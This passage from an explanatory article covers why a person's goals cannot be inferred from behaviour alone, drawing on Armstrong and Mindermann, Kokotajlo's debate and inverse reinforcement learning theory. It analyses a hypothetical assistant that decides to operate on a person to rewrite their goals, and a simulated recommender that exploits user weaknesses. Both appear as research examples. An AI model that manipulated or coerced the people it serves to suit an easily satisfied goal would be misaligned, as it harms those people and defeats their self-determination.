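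The proof pairs each reward function with its opposite. Take the reward function R with the largest gap between the best possible total, M, and the worst possible total, m. The largest regret any policy can have is then M − m. Suppose the machine's policy earns v under R, so its regret is M − v. Under the opposite reward function, −R, the same policy earns −v and the best possible total is −m, so its regret is v − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one is half of M − m or more. The machine can't rule out either reward function, because both are compatible with everything the person does.

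A machine might have to decide whether the person on the sofa will run or rest this Tuesday. The option the person values is worth 1, and the other is worth 0. Choosing either one risks the maximum regret of 1. If the machine tosses a coin, the expected regret is ½ whichever option the person values, and no strategy has a lower worst-case expected regret.

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves more generally that if the set of possible goals is varied enough, every policy loses at least half of the attainable value under some goal in the set. In one of its examples, no policy can do better than alternating between two states, which would be like sending the person running every other Tuesday.

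By this standard, tossing coins is even better than copying the person. In the toy case with two situations, a machine that copies the person has a regret of 2 if the person's reward function favours the opposite of everything they do. A machine that tosses a coin in each situation has an expected regret of at most 1. Nobody would want the coin-tossing machine, which comes out ahead only because the calculation includes the possibility that people always act against their own goals. Almost everyone would reject that possibility, but rejecting it requires an assumption about the planner.

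The bound also concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show large losses are likely. An observer who is 90% sure that the person values rest can choose rest and expect to lose only 0.1. The bound means only that this confidence has to come from something other than behaviour.

Gorman and Armstrong simulated a less extreme case, in which a program recommends one of 1,000 videos each day and earns a point whenever the user watches to the end. Some features of a video, such as its genre, relate to what the user enjoys, while others, such as cliffhangers, are tricks that keep people watching. The chance that the user finishes a video is e^(−a² − b²), where a is the distance between the video and the user's preferences, and b is the distance between its tricks and the user's weaknesses.

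In the simulation, a program that knew both the user's preferences and weaknesses, and therefore the user's whole policy, got users to finish about 77% of its videos. A program that always chose the video closest to the user's preferences got them to finish about 46%. Gorman and Armstrong scored the users' benefit as 10 − 100a² for watching a video and 0 for doing something else. The users' benefit was about −2.4 with the first program and +3 with the second. These values depend on the formula, so they don't show how much real websites help or harm people. But designers who took finishing a video as proof of enjoying it would wrongly conclude that the first program served users better, and they might not notice their mistake.

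### When changing the person pays

A machine that can influence people can change them until their behaviour fits a goal that is easy to satisfy, instead of guessing their goals. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss this in an appendix to their paper. In their mild example, a system shows people manipulative advertisements and concludes from their purchases that they really like the products. Their extreme example is coercive brain surgery.

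When an intervention changes behaviour, it can be hard to say whether it has changed the underlying goal. Armstrong's blog post *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* describes a simple machine that keeps pressing one button until an outsider presses a switch, and then keeps pressing a different one. The switch might stop the machine from pursuing its goal, as coercive surgery would. It might free the machine from an annoying social obligation, so that it can finally do what it wants. Or it might change which button the machine enjoys. The machine's complete program fits all three descriptions. One commenter objected that the machine is simpler inside than a thermostat, and another asked what a retractable pen wants. It may well make no sense to ask what such a simple device wants, but people do argue about whether a new medication has changed a friend's values or finally allowed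 the friend to act on them.

In the appendix, an assistant makes one decision, which is whether to operate on a person. If it leaves them alone, they follow their usual policy, which is the best one for their ordinary reward function R. If it operates, it chooses a new reward function, Rᵃ, and makes them follow the best policy for Rᵃ from then on. The person's full policy covers both possibilities. Most people would say that the operation overrides the person's goals, which are still R. But the full policy is equally compatible with the person's real goal always having been "R if nobody operates on me, and Rᵃ if somebody does". Behaviour can't rule this out, so a cautious assistant might give it a small probability, ε.

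The assistant compares two expected values:

- Leaving the person alone is worth V\*(R), because the two possible goals agree when there is no operation.
- Operating is worth ε × V\*(Rᵃ) + (1 − ε) × V(πᵃ, R), where πᵃ is the policy that the person follows after the operation.

Suppose the person's ordinary life is worth 5 and ε is 1%. The assistant chooses an Rᵃ that gives one point for every minute spent sitting still. After the operation, the person will happily sit still for 1,000 minutes and earn 1,000 points under Rᵃ, but sitting still is worth nothing under R. Operating has an expected value of 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 0 = 10, compared with 5 for leaving the person alone. The assistant therefore operates, even though it is 99% sure that this will destroy everything the person values.

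Armstrong and Mindermann compare this with Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a small chance of so large a reward is worth taking. The assistant is in a worse position in one way, because it can choose the reward by searching through every possible Rᵃ for one that is very easy to satisfy.

The result depends on how the two reward functions are scaled. The person's behaviour doesn't show that a point for sitting still is worth as much as a point from their ordinary life. If the assistant rescaled both functions so that the best possible total was 1, leaving the person alone would be worth about 1 and operating only 0.01. The calculation also assumes that R deducts nothing for the operation itself. If R deducted 6 points, operating would be worth 0.01 × 1,000 − 0.99 × 6 = 4.06, and the assistant would leave the person alone unless it found an Rᵃ worth,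 say, 2,000.

*Rationalising humans*, another blog post, describes a version of the problem that doesn't depend on an unlikely goal. Suppose the second friend is right that the person on the sofa wants to run in both situations, and the assistant knows this for certain. Left alone, the person gets a reward of 1 out of a possible 2. An operation that stopped them from ever giving in to tiredness would raise the reward to 2. The same reasoning applies to anyone who isn't perfectly rational, and changing the scale of the rewards makes no difference because only one reward function is involved.

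Armstrong and Mindermann define overriding a person's goals as putting them in a situation where their policy has high regret. By this definition, the operation on the tired runner doesn't override the runner's goals. Leaving the runner alone might even count as overriding them, because the definition has no neutral starting point. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their framework doesn't yet capture ideas like mental integrity or self-determination.

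The obvious remedy is to include a strong preference against forced surgery in the reward function. The person's policy contains evidence for one, since almost anyone would refuse the operation and fight to prevent it. But an assistant that knew only the policy could explain the refusal either as a sign that the person values being left as they are or as a mistake made out of fear, like that of a patient who runs away from a vaccination.

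## Whether the simplest explanation reveals the goal

Computer science has many *no free lunch* theorems, which show that learning is impossible without assumptions, but they are rarely an obstacle in practice. David Wolpert and William Macready proved the best-known one in 1997. It shows that all methods of searching for the best solution to a problem perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. On real problems, some methods do much better than others, because real problems have far more pattern than problems drawn at random.

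A simplicity prior is the usual way to take advantage of this. Suppose a person has run on each of the last 52 Saturdays. The record fits the rule that they run every Saturday, but it also fits the rule that they run every Saturday for 52 weeks and then never again. An observer who gives every possible future the same probability learns nothing from the record about next Saturday. But a description of the second rule has to include the week when the running ends. Specifying one week out of a thousand takes about ten extra bits, so a simplicity prior makes that rule about a thousand times less probable. Designers of learning programs do something similar, called *regularisation*, when they penalise complicated models.

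Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue that a simplicity prior doesn't help rule out the planner that always returns the same policy, whatever the person wants. They make this argument in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, an early version of their paper on Occam's razor. The planner looks contrived, and Armstrong recalls in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* that he at first thought description length might help.

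### Three mechanical explanations

A *degenerate pair* is a compatible pair that anyone could build mechanically from the policy, with no idea of what the person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three:

- The *indifferent planner* returns the person's policy whatever the reward function, and its partner is the reward function that gives 0 to everything. On this account, the person on the sofa follows a routine and doesn't care about any of it.
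- The *greedy planner* picks the action with the highest immediate reward. Its partner gives 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, which here means 1 for resting on weekday evenings and running on weekend mornings. On this account, the person wants exactly what they do.
- The *anti-greedy planner* picks the action with the lowest immediate reward. Its partner gives −1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else. On this account, the person always does the thing they hate most.

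All three pairs produce the right policy, but a machine that tried to satisfy the reward functions would act differently under each. If it accepted the indifferent pair, it would have no reason to do anything. If it accepted the greedy pair, it would leave the person's week as it is. If it accepted the anti-greedy pair, it would send them running on weekday evenings and keep them on the sofa at weekends.

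The toy case requires no planning ahead, so picking the highest immediate reward is fully rational there, and the greedy pair is the same as the first friend's opinion. As an account of a whole life, the greedy pair is absurd. It would mean that the dinner guest wanted to knock over the wine, and that a traveller who boards the wrong train wanted to go to the wrong town.

### Why no explanation is much shorter

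Armstrong and Mindermann prove in two steps that each degenerate pair is almost as simple as the simplest compatible pair (Proposition 7). K(x) denotes the description length of x.

Every compatible pair already contains the policy. Take the shortest program for any compatible pair (p, R) and add an instruction to apply p to R. The longer program outputs π, so if the instruction takes a bits,

K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + a.

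In the other direction, a program for the policy is nearly a program for each degenerate pair. The indifferent planner needs only an instruction to ignore the reward function and run the policy's program. The greedy pair's reward function runs the policy's program, compares the output with the action in question, and returns 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch each of these additions in a few lines of code. If the longest of them takes b bits, then for every degenerate pair

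K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(π) + b.

Putting the two together gives

K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(p, R) + c, where c = a + b.

This holds for every compatible pair (p, R), including the simplest, so no compatible pair is more than c bits shorter than any of the degenerate pairs. Suppose a person's policy takes a billion bits to describe, the instruction takes 50 and the additions take at most 250. Then every compatible pair takes at least 999,999,950 bits, and each degenerate pair takes at most 1,000,000,250.

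The result matters only if c is small, and that depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the intended pair and every other pair takes a billion symbols. To exclude such languages, Armstrong and Mindermann assume a "reasonable" language, in which it takes little code to apply a function, pick the highest or lowest number from a list, return zero or insert a minus sign. Ordinary programming languages seem to qualify. But the assumption doesn't specify how large c is, and a reviewer of their paper pointed out that the constant in their proof could be large and asked for an upper bound.

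If the description lengths of two planner-reward pairs differ by only a few hundred bits, a change of language could reverse which one is simpler. *Kolmogorov Complexity, Solomonoff Induction, and the Philosophical Limits of Aligned AGI* (2026) nevertheless concludes that description length is a property of the object itself, because a change of language shifts it by no more than a constant. This is fair when comparing a novel with a page of repeated letters, whose description lengths differ by far more than the constant.

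### Reversing every goal

Proposition 8 is about the intended pair itself. For any planner p, Armstrong and Mindermann define a negated planner −p by the rule −p(R) = p(−R). If p(R) = π, then

−p(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π,

so putting a minus sign in front of both parts always gives another compatible pair. In a reasonable language, two minus signs take very little code. Negating twice brings back the original, so neither pair can be much longer than the other.

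Suppose the second friend is right, and the intended pair combines the tired planner with a reward function that gives 1 to running in both situations. The negated planner also rests on weekday evenings whatever the reward function, but at weekends it picks the action with the lowest reward. The negated reward function gives −1 to running and 0 to resting. Together they produce rest on weekday evenings and running at weekends, the same behaviour as the intended pair. But a machine that accepted the negated pair would keep the person resting all week, which has a regret of 2 under the second friend's reward function, the highest possible.

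Proposition 8 would matter even if the intended pair were the simplest, because a machine following an only slightly longer description would do the opposite of what the person wants.

### Penalising slow programs

Description length doesn't measure how long a program runs, and the greedy pair looks inefficient. To choose an action, the greedy planner computes the reward of every option, which means running the policy's program again each time. One choice among 26 buttons would take 26 runs. A prior that also penalised slow programs might favour more sensible explanations.

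Armstrong and Mindermann consider two such measures in an appendix. One adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program, and the other adds the running time itself. Neither helps rule out the indifferent pair, because it runs the policy's program once and ignores the reward function, which makes it about as fast as the policy.

Armstrong and Mindermann's Proposition 10 needs an extra assumption for the greedy and anti-greedy pairs, that a planner can read the code of the reward function as well as call it. The planner first checks whether the code has the form "run this program and return 1 if the output matches the action". If it does, the planner runs that program once and takes the action it outputs. Otherwise, the planner compares the rewards in the usual way. This shortcut never changes the planner's choice, but it removes the repeated runs. Armstrong and Mindermann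 only sketch the proof. With the logarithmic measure, the shortcut is hardly necessary, because taking 26 times as long adds fewer than five bits.

Limiting only the reward function's complexity doesn't exclude the indifferent pair, whose reward function is as simple as possible, and limiting only the planner's complexity doesn't exclude the greedy pair, whose planner is very simple. Requiring both parts to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but a combination that uses the indifferent pair in half of all situations and the greedy pair in the other half could still meet that requirement.

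The toy case shows how hard it can be to recognise such a mixture. The tired planner follows the person's routine on weekday evenings, whatever the reward function, and is greedy at weekends. A mechanical mixture would pair this planner with a reward function that assigns value only to running at weekends. The second friend's explanation has the same planner, but its reward function also assigns value to running on weekday evenings, so the two explanations differ in one number out of four.

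Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, introduced *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* when the AI Alignment Forum reposted it. He notes that its proof concerns description length and doesn't clearly extend to every kind of regularisation, but he still takes it as a sign that other kinds would fail too. A commenter argued that anyone who proposes another kind should be able to explain what is special about it.

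### Whether the intended pair is longer

Propositions 7 and 8 follow from the assumption of a reasonable language, but neither shows that the degenerate pairs are simpler than the intended pair. Proposition 7 allows the intended pair to be up to c bits shorter than a degenerate one, so the intended pair could still be the simplest of all. Armstrong and Mindermann believe that the intended pair is much more complex than the simplest compatible pairs. They state this as Conjecture 9 and give three arguments for it.

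Any reasonable account of a person is very complicated. It would have to cover time inconsistency, loss aversion and hundreds of other biases that psychologists have recorded, as well as forgetfulness, false beliefs and limits on planning. Philosophers and economists have also tried for many years to separate people's goals from their mistakes, and nobody has found a simple method.

The remaining argument is about information. The intended pair shows what a person does and also where they go wrong, whereas the policy shows only what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann measure part of this extra information with a bias function,

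B(s) = R(s, π(s)) − max R(s, a),

where the maximum is over all actions a in the situation s. It compares the immediate reward for what the person does with the highest immediate reward available. In the toy case it takes these values:

| Explanation | B on weekday evenings | B on weekend mornings |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent pair | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy pair | 0 | 0 |
| Anti-greedy pair | −1 | −1 |
| Second friend's pair | −1 | 0 |

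For each degenerate pair, B is the same in every situation, so a few bits are enough to describe it however many situations there are. For the second friend's pair, B varies between situations, and over a whole life it would vary from one decision to the next. A program for the intended pair would have to contain all that variation.

In the early version of their paper, Armstrong and Mindermann turned this into a conditional theorem. Let C be enough bits to cover any one of the routine steps, such as inserting minus signs. Suppose that describing the policy and the intended pair's bias function together takes more than 5C bits beyond describing the policy alone. Adding C bits to a program for the intended pair is enough to make it output the policy and the bias function, so the intended pair must take more than 4C bits beyond the policy. The degenerate pairs take at most 4C bits beyond the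 policy, so all of them are simpler than the intended pair.

The argument then depends on the assumption, which fails if a short program can compute a person's mistakes from their policy. The reviewer who asked about the constant called the assumption strong and unjustified, and thought Armstrong and Mindermann had picked 5 to make the proof work. After reading their response, the reviewer found the assumption convincing and raised the paper's score.

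Nobody can settle the conjecture by measuring the two description lengths, because no program can compute description length. If one could, a slightly longer program could use it to find and print the first string whose description length exceeds a billion bits. Writing the number one billion takes only about 30 bits, so this program would be short, yet it would print a string that by definition has no short program. People can find a short program for something, but in general they can't prove that no shorter one exists. The evidence for and against the conjecture is therefore indirect.

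### The comparison with physics

Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI safety researcher, thought the three arguments failed. He replied in October 2019 on the discussion site LessWrong with a post titled *Occam's Razor May Be Sufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (GreaterWrong, 2019).

Kokotajlo's main objection is that the same argument would defeat Occam's razor in physics. Physicists explain the history of the universe with laws that turn initial conditions into that history, much as a planner turns a reward function into a policy. Degenerate explanations are also possible here. The initial conditions could be empty, with a single law that this exact history happens, or they could contain the entire history, with laws that do nothing. Both can use the shortest program for the history, so they are almost as simple as the simplest explanation.

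The three arguments for the conjecture also have counterparts in physics, yet few people would conclude from these that Occam's razor can't lead physicists to the true laws. The true laws and initial conditions are complicated. They contain more information than the history, because they also determine what would have happened if things had started differently. And physicists have worked on them for centuries without finishing.

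Kokotajlo also describes how Occam's razor could work for people. The intended pair may be the simplest way to generate the policy, a possibility he calls the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis. Every degenerate pair contains a program for the policy. If the shortest such program applies the intended planner to the intended reward function, each degenerate pair contains the intended pair plus some extra code. The intended pair would then be slightly simpler than the degenerate pairs, and Proposition 7 would still be true.

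The simplest explanation does seem to reveal the goal of some simple machines. Suppose a chess program looks two moves ahead and picks the line that leaves it with the most valuable pieces. A list of its moves in every position would be astronomically long, so the shortest description of its policy is probably the search plus the values of the pieces. Under the greedy pair, the program's goal is to play whatever the two-move search recommends, which takes more words to describe and adds nothing. Armstrong conceded a related point in a talk about Occam's razor, that a plain search algorithm is short and leaves little room for competing interpretations.

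Armstrong rejected the comparison with physics because physicists want to predict what happens, which for people corresponds to finding the policy. A physicist with unlimited data and perfect reasoning would have nothing left to do, but someone who knew a person's whole policy would still have to decide what the person wants. Kokotajlo replied that physicists also want to know what would have happened in other circumstances. If the only law is that this exact history happens, posting nuclear launch codes on the internet would have changed nothing, because the same history would have happened anyway.

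Other commenters found a more important difference. Laws of nature apply under many conditions, and experimenters can create new ones to test them, whereas a person's planner has only ever worked with that person's own reward function. A supposed law that merely lists one laboratory's history fails as soon as someone sets up a new experiment. This difference weakens the comparison considerably, but it doesn't refute the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis, which concerns only the length of programs.

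Kokotajlo also suspects that Occam's razor is insufficient, but for other reasons. The shortest program for someone's policy might simulate a whole universe with simple laws, wait until its inhabitants write the policy somewhere easy to find, and read it out. Such a program would reveal nothing about the person, so he prefers a prior that penalises slow programs. He accepts that Armstrong and Mindermann's argument would apply to this prior if it worked, but he thinks it has the same gap, because the intended pair might be the simplest explanation by that measure.

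He also gives an example in which people seem to infer goals by Occam's razor. Someone says they care about the poor, but gives little, gives publicly, and gives to ineffective charities. They may really care about the poor and have a separate excuse for each fact, or they may want others, and themselves, to believe that they care. The two explanations fit the behaviour equally well, but the second is simpler, and many people would accept it for that reason. The example supports a modest role for simplicity, but the people judging the donor are choosing between two explanations that already look sensible. They never consider that the donor might hate all of their own actions and be trying to be as miserable as possible, so they have already used assumptions about human goals before they compare the explanations for simplicity.

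### Zipped files and missing rewards

In the exchange that followed, Armstrong relied mainly on the information about biases. He compared the policy and the biases to two images in a compressed file. The file for a degenerate pair unpacks into a picture of the policy and a blank picture, because such a pair attributes either no bias to the person or the same bias everywhere. The other file unpacks into the same picture of the policy and a large, detailed picture of the person's biases. If the detailed picture is at least partly independent of the policy, the second file has to be larger.

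Kokotajlo objected that this argument assumes what it is supposed to prove. An explanation can contain more information than a policy without having a longer description. For example, "twenty 9s" is shorter than the number written out, even though it also shows how to spell "twenty". If the intended pair is the shortest way to generate the policy, anyone who finds that shortest program needs no extra information to get the biases.

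A standard result about description length, which *Kolmogorov Complexity, Solomonoff Induction, and the Philosophical Limits of Aligned AGI* calls the chain rule, shows exactly where they disagree. Applied to the policy and the biases,

K(π, B) ≈ K(π) + K(B | π),

where K(B | π) is the length of the shortest program that produces the biases when it can consult the policy. Armstrong's argument works if K(B | π) is large. Kokotajlo's hypothesis implies that it is close to zero.

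The number of bits needed to describe a person's mistakes can vary enormously. Suppose someone makes a million decisions, 10% of them are mistakes, and which ones can't be predicted from the policy. Recording where the mistakes are then takes about 0.47 bits per decision, or 470,000 bits in total, even with a perfectly efficient code. But if resting is a mistake whenever the person is tired, and nothing else is a mistake, a hundred bits or so might describe them all.

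Armstrong conceded that a simple way to derive the biases might exist, but he thought anyone who believed in one should provide it, and he counted the failure to find one as evidence that none exists. That evidence is fairly weak, because people are bad at finding the shortest program for anything complicated. He explained more convincingly why the task looks easier than it is. People have a built-in understanding of other minds, which lets them separate someone's goals from their mistakes with little effort. But nobody knows how to write that understanding as code, and a program for the intended pair would have to include it.

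*Preferences and biases, the information argument* restates Armstrong's position that biases and preferences together contain more information than the full policy. A commenter doubted this because behaviour contains a lot of information unrelated to preferences. The reply was that "people are always fully rational" is a complete explanation of behaviour and strictly simpler than any explanation that includes biases. Kokotajlo disputes that it is strictly simpler.

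Shah gave a different reason to doubt the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis. He would be astonished if people's behaviour were driven by trying to maximise a reward function in their heads. The chess program has a reward function because a programmer put it there. If a person's behaviour comes instead from many interacting processes, as Christiano thinks, the shortest program for the policy would describe those processes. Turning that program into a planner-reward pair would require extra code, and the shortest extra code is the kind that produces degenerate pairs.

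This is probably the best argument for the conjecture, although it rests on a view of the brain rather than a proof. It also makes the intended pair harder to define. Kokotajlo expects better theories of the mind to describe many components, and people will then have to debate which ones a machine should serve and which it should try to outperform. Armstrong regards dividing a person into a planner and a reward function as a way of treating people that helps others predict or satisfy them, and he agrees that the division isn't a natural fact about the world.

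### How much a few bits matter

Saying that two explanations have "comparable complexity" can mislead, because each extra bit of complexity halves an explanation's starting probability. An explanation that is simpler by c bits starts out 2ᶜ times as probable as the other.

| Lead in bits | How many times more probable the shorter explanation is |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 10 | about 1,000 |
| 20 | about 1 million |
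| 100 | about 10³⁰ |
| 300 | about 2 × 10⁹⁰ |

In the earlier example, c was 300 bits, which is tiny compared with a billion-bit policy. But Proposition 7 would still allow the intended pair to be 300 bits shorter than every degenerate pair, and a simplicity prior would then overwhelmingly favour it. The proposition would also allow the intended pair to be a million bits longer, and the prior would then practically rule it out. Proposition 7 alone therefore doesn't show that Occam's razor fails. That conclusion requires the conjecture, or some other reason to think that the intended pair isn't shorter than every degenerate pair.

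The chain rule is also too imprecise to decide between explanations of nearly equal length. It holds only up to an error proportional to the logarithm of the total description length. For a policy that takes a billion bits to describe, the logarithm is about 30, and even an error of 30 bits could change the relative probability of two explanations by a factor of a billion. The rule is precise enough to establish a gap of 470,000 bits, but not to show which of two explanations is shorter when they differ by 20 bits.

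The number of rivals matters too. Shah argued that if many explanations are about as complex as the correct one, the chance that the correct one is the simplest is close to zero. Kokotajlo answered that similar complexity is not the same complexity, and that adding an unnecessary twist to a theory always makes it longer. Both points can be right. If there are a million rivals and each is 30 bits longer than the intended pair, together they are only about a thousandth as probable as the intended pair. If each is only ten bits longer, together they are almost a thousand times more probable. Some rivals would be harmless because their reward functions would be nearly the same as the intended one, but a degenerate pair would not be.

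The same arithmetic affects Proposition 8. If each minus sign takes eight bits, the intended pair starts out 2¹⁶ = 65,536 times more probable than its negation, but this lead depends on the language. Programmers who write route planners often assign a number to each road and look for the route with the lowest total. In a language whose standard planner minimises in this way, the shortest account of someone who loves running might pair that planner with a reward function that gives −1 to running. A machine that took that −1 as the person's real reward would keep them from running.

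Kokotajlo thought that this objection, too, would prove too much, since anyone can add two cancelling reversals to any theory. Armstrong replied that Occam's razor works elsewhere, so goals must be a special case. Goals are special because of how people use the answer. A pair of reversals in physics, like the invisible angels, would change nothing that engineers build, but a reversed reward function would make a machine meant to help a person work against them.

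Armstrong was not very worried about the three degenerate pairs, because two bits of information would be enough to exclude them all. For example, someone could tell the machine that people have goals and sometimes fail to achieve them. But other explanations nearly as bad would remain, such as one in which the person wants exactly what they do except on their birthday, when everything they do is a mistake. Excluding each of these would take more information. Armstrong argued that by the time only the intended pair was left, the designers would have specified it by hand.

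Whether that is true depends on the same unknown number. If the intended pair is k bits longer than the simplest compatible pair, there could be roughly 2ᵏ explanations at least as simple as the intended one, and about k well-chosen yes-or-no answers would single out the right one. A designer who answered one question a minute, day and night, would need 20 minutes if k is 20 and almost eleven months if k is 470,000.

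Designers also have to know the right answers. In his talk, Armstrong described a programmer whose clickbait filter removes an article that it should have kept. To fix what seems to be a bug, the programmer adds a personal judgement about what counts as clickbait. That judgement doesn't come from the data, though it works tolerably well because people's values are similar.

Armstrong hopes designers won't have to supply most of the information one bit at a time. *Preferences and biases, the information argument* suggests that a machine that understands human concepts well might need only a short instruction to treat a collection of psychology research as roughly true. That research already classifies thousands of choices as biased or unbiased. In the talk, Armstrong guessed that the hardest part might be the first 2% of the work, which is giving a machine enough assumptions to use the research.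 Even a short instruction would be a normative assumption, because psychologists had to judge which choices were mistakes before they could call them biases.

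## What an assumed model of mistakes can recover

Researchers who infer goals from behaviour usually assume a planner, so the theorem that every behaviour fits every goal doesn't apply to their methods. With the planner fixed, they can learn a good deal about what someone wants from how that person behaves, but the accuracy of their conclusions depends on the accuracy of the planner.

### From choices to preferences

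Suppose an observer assumes that the person on the sofa is fully rational, so they never choose an action that scores lower than the alternative. If both actions score the same, they may take either. The person rests on weekday evenings, so resting must score at least as much as running then. Three of the four possible pairs of scores allow this: 1 for resting and 0 for running, 1 for both, or 0 for both. Three pairs also remain for weekend mornings, so the assumption cuts the 16 reward functions to 3 × 3 = 9. (The earlier count of three used a rational planner that always rests when the scores are equal.)

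One of the nine reward functions gives 0 to everything, so even if we assume the person is perfectly rational, we can't conclude that they want anything. The second friend's reward function is not among the nine, because a rational person who wanted to run on weekday evenings would do so.

A rational person's choices show which action they prefer, but not by how much. A *Boltzmann planner* reveals this too. It makes better actions exponentially more likely, and a number β sets how reliable the person is. When a choice has no later consequences, the probability of an action is proportional to e^(βR), where R is its reward. Suppose the person now rests on 90% of weekday evenings and runs on the other 10%, and that rewards can be any number. Then

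e^(β × R(rest)) / e^(β × R(run)) = 0.9 / 0.1 = 9,

so R(rest) − R(run) = ln 9 / β, or about 2.2 / β.

| Assumed reliability β | Reward for resting minus reward for running |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 4.4 |
| −1 | −2.2 |

Halving β doubles the difference, because a less reliable person needs a stronger preference to rest 90% of the time. With a negative β, worse actions are more likely, so the same evenings on the sofa would mean that the person would rather run. The second friend believes something like this about weekday evenings. All four rows fit the behaviour equally well.

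If β is positive and the same in both situations, the observer can compare the strengths of the two preferences without knowing its value. Suppose the person runs on 75% of weekend mornings. Their weekend preference for running is then ln 3 / β, which is half their weekday preference for rest, ln 9 / β. This comparison fails if tiredness makes the person less reliable on weekdays.

Mistakes can be useful evidence to an observer who understands them. If someone prefers to rest but mistakenly does something else 10% of the time, the observer can infer how strongly they prefer it, whereas always resting would show only that they prefer it. In simulations, *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) found that irrational behaviour sometimes made inference harder and sometimes made it easier, provided that the observer knew the kind of irrationality.

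### What a correct planner leaves open

Some ambiguity remains even when the planner is right, and part of it is harmless. Counting rewards in cents instead of dollars doesn't change what a rational person does, and neither does paying them an extra dollar whatever they choose. So a reward function that gives four places the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 leads to the same behaviour as one that gives them 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) calls this *representational* ambiguity, and no experiment can remove it.

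Amin and Singh contrast it with *experimental* ambiguity, which arises because the observer has seen too few environments. A mouse that turns left in a maze may want the cheese on the left or may be avoiding something on the right, and a different maze could show which. They proved that an experimenter who can freely choose where each action leads needs only a small number of environments to remove this ambiguity. The one exception is that no number of mazes can rule out that the mouse wants nothing, because a mouse that wants nothing could behave in any way.

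The timing of rewards creates a further ambiguity. People usually care less about later rewards, and a *discount factor* γ measures this. If γ is 0.5, a reward one step away counts for half as much as the same reward now. Suppose the person on the sofa has this discount factor. They can spend the evening watching television, or walk to the park and then either run or turn back. The table gives two possible sets of rewards.

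| Action | Someone who loves running | Someone who likes the walk |
|---|---|---|
| Watching television | 6 | 6 |
| Walking to the park | 0 | 4 |
| Running at the park | 10 | 2 |
| Turning back without a run | 0 | −8 |

An evening at the park is worth 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5 to the person who loves running and 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 5 to the person who likes the walk. Both prefer television by 1. If they were at the park, both would prefer running to turning back by 10. They behave identically under the rational planner, and also under the Boltzmann planner, because its choices depend only on these differences.

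Ng, Harada and Russell described this kind of change in 1999 and called it *potential shaping*. It gives every situation s a number Φ(s), its potential, and changes the reward function to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where the action a takes the person from s to s′. Each step adds the discounted potential of the next situation, and the following step takes it away again. Over a whole evening, everything cancels except the potential of the starting point, which is the same whatever the person does. In the table, the park has a potential of 8 and everywhere else has 0.

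Choices also don't reveal how a reward varies with chance outcomes. If there is a 50% chance of rain, a run worth 4 in dry weather and 0 in the rain leads to the same choices as a run worth 2 in any weather. Skalse and colleagues proved in 2022 that, for a Boltzmann planner with a known β, potential shaping and this averaging over chance are the only ambiguities left. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) adds that neither affects how a reward function ranks policies, as long as the discount factor and the environment stay the same.

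Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out how much information about the reward function is missing from a policy. With n situations and k actions, a reward function contains n × k numbers. A policy supplies only n × (k − 1), because the probabilities in each situation must add up to 1. That leaves n numbers free, one for each situation. Cao and colleagues prove that, for a planner much like the Boltzmann one, an observer can choose these n numbers at will, and each choice gives exactly one reward function that explains the policy.

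They also show that observing the same person under two different discount factors, or in environments that differ enough, removes this freedom except for an unknown constant. They give conditions for tasks of fixed length too, extending a result by Kim and colleagues from the same year. As a deadline approaches, fewer future rewards remain to influence the person's choices, so comparing behaviour at different stages helps to separate immediate rewards from later ones.

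In the example, the observer could close the park and see whether the person still sets out. If they do, they probably like the walk. But this test assumes that a walk is worth the same wherever it leads. Cao and colleagues similarly assume that reward depends only on the situation and the action. If the reward may also depend on the outcome, no change of environment can rule out potential shaping.

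Observing behaviour in more environments doesn't reveal the planner, though. A mouse that always does what is worst for it behaves in every maze exactly like a rational mouse with the opposite goals, so Amin and Singh's method would keep inferring the wrong goals. Armstrong and Mindermann treat this as a separate and worse kind of ambiguity, because watching someone in many tasks may not resolve it.

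### Correcting impatience

Potential shaping is harmless if the machine plans with the same discount factor as the person, but it causes problems when the machine tries to correct the person's impatience. Suppose the machine is given the person's discount factor of 0.5, treats it as a mistake, and plans with 0.9 instead. The park is then worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 to someone who loves running, which is more than television, but 4 + 0.9 × 2 = 5.8 to someone who likes the walk, which is still less than television. The machine has the right planner and complete knowledge of the policy, but it can't determine whether a more patient version of this person would go running.

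Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* that this problem is very common. In any task that always ends within a fixed number of steps and in which the person's choices affect what happens next, every reward function has an alternative that produces the same behaviour but has different best policies under another way of discounting. The only exception is when the two ways of discounting treat the first step of delay alike.

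Skalse and Abate's result also covers *hyperbolic discounting*, which many psychologists think describes people better than a constant discount factor. Someone who discounts hyperbolically may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but take the $100 when day 30 arrives. In the version they use, a reward t steps away counts for 1/(1 + t) of its full value.

They give the example of a gym membership that costs 1, followed by exercise that costs 16 and benefits worth 30. Before joining, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so joining looks worthwhile. After joining, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home looks better. Three people with these rewards could behave in three ways:

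- A *resolute* person sticks to the original plan, so they join and exercise.
- A *naive* person expects to stick to the plan but doesn't, so they join and then go home.
- A *sophisticated* person foresees the change of mind and never joins.

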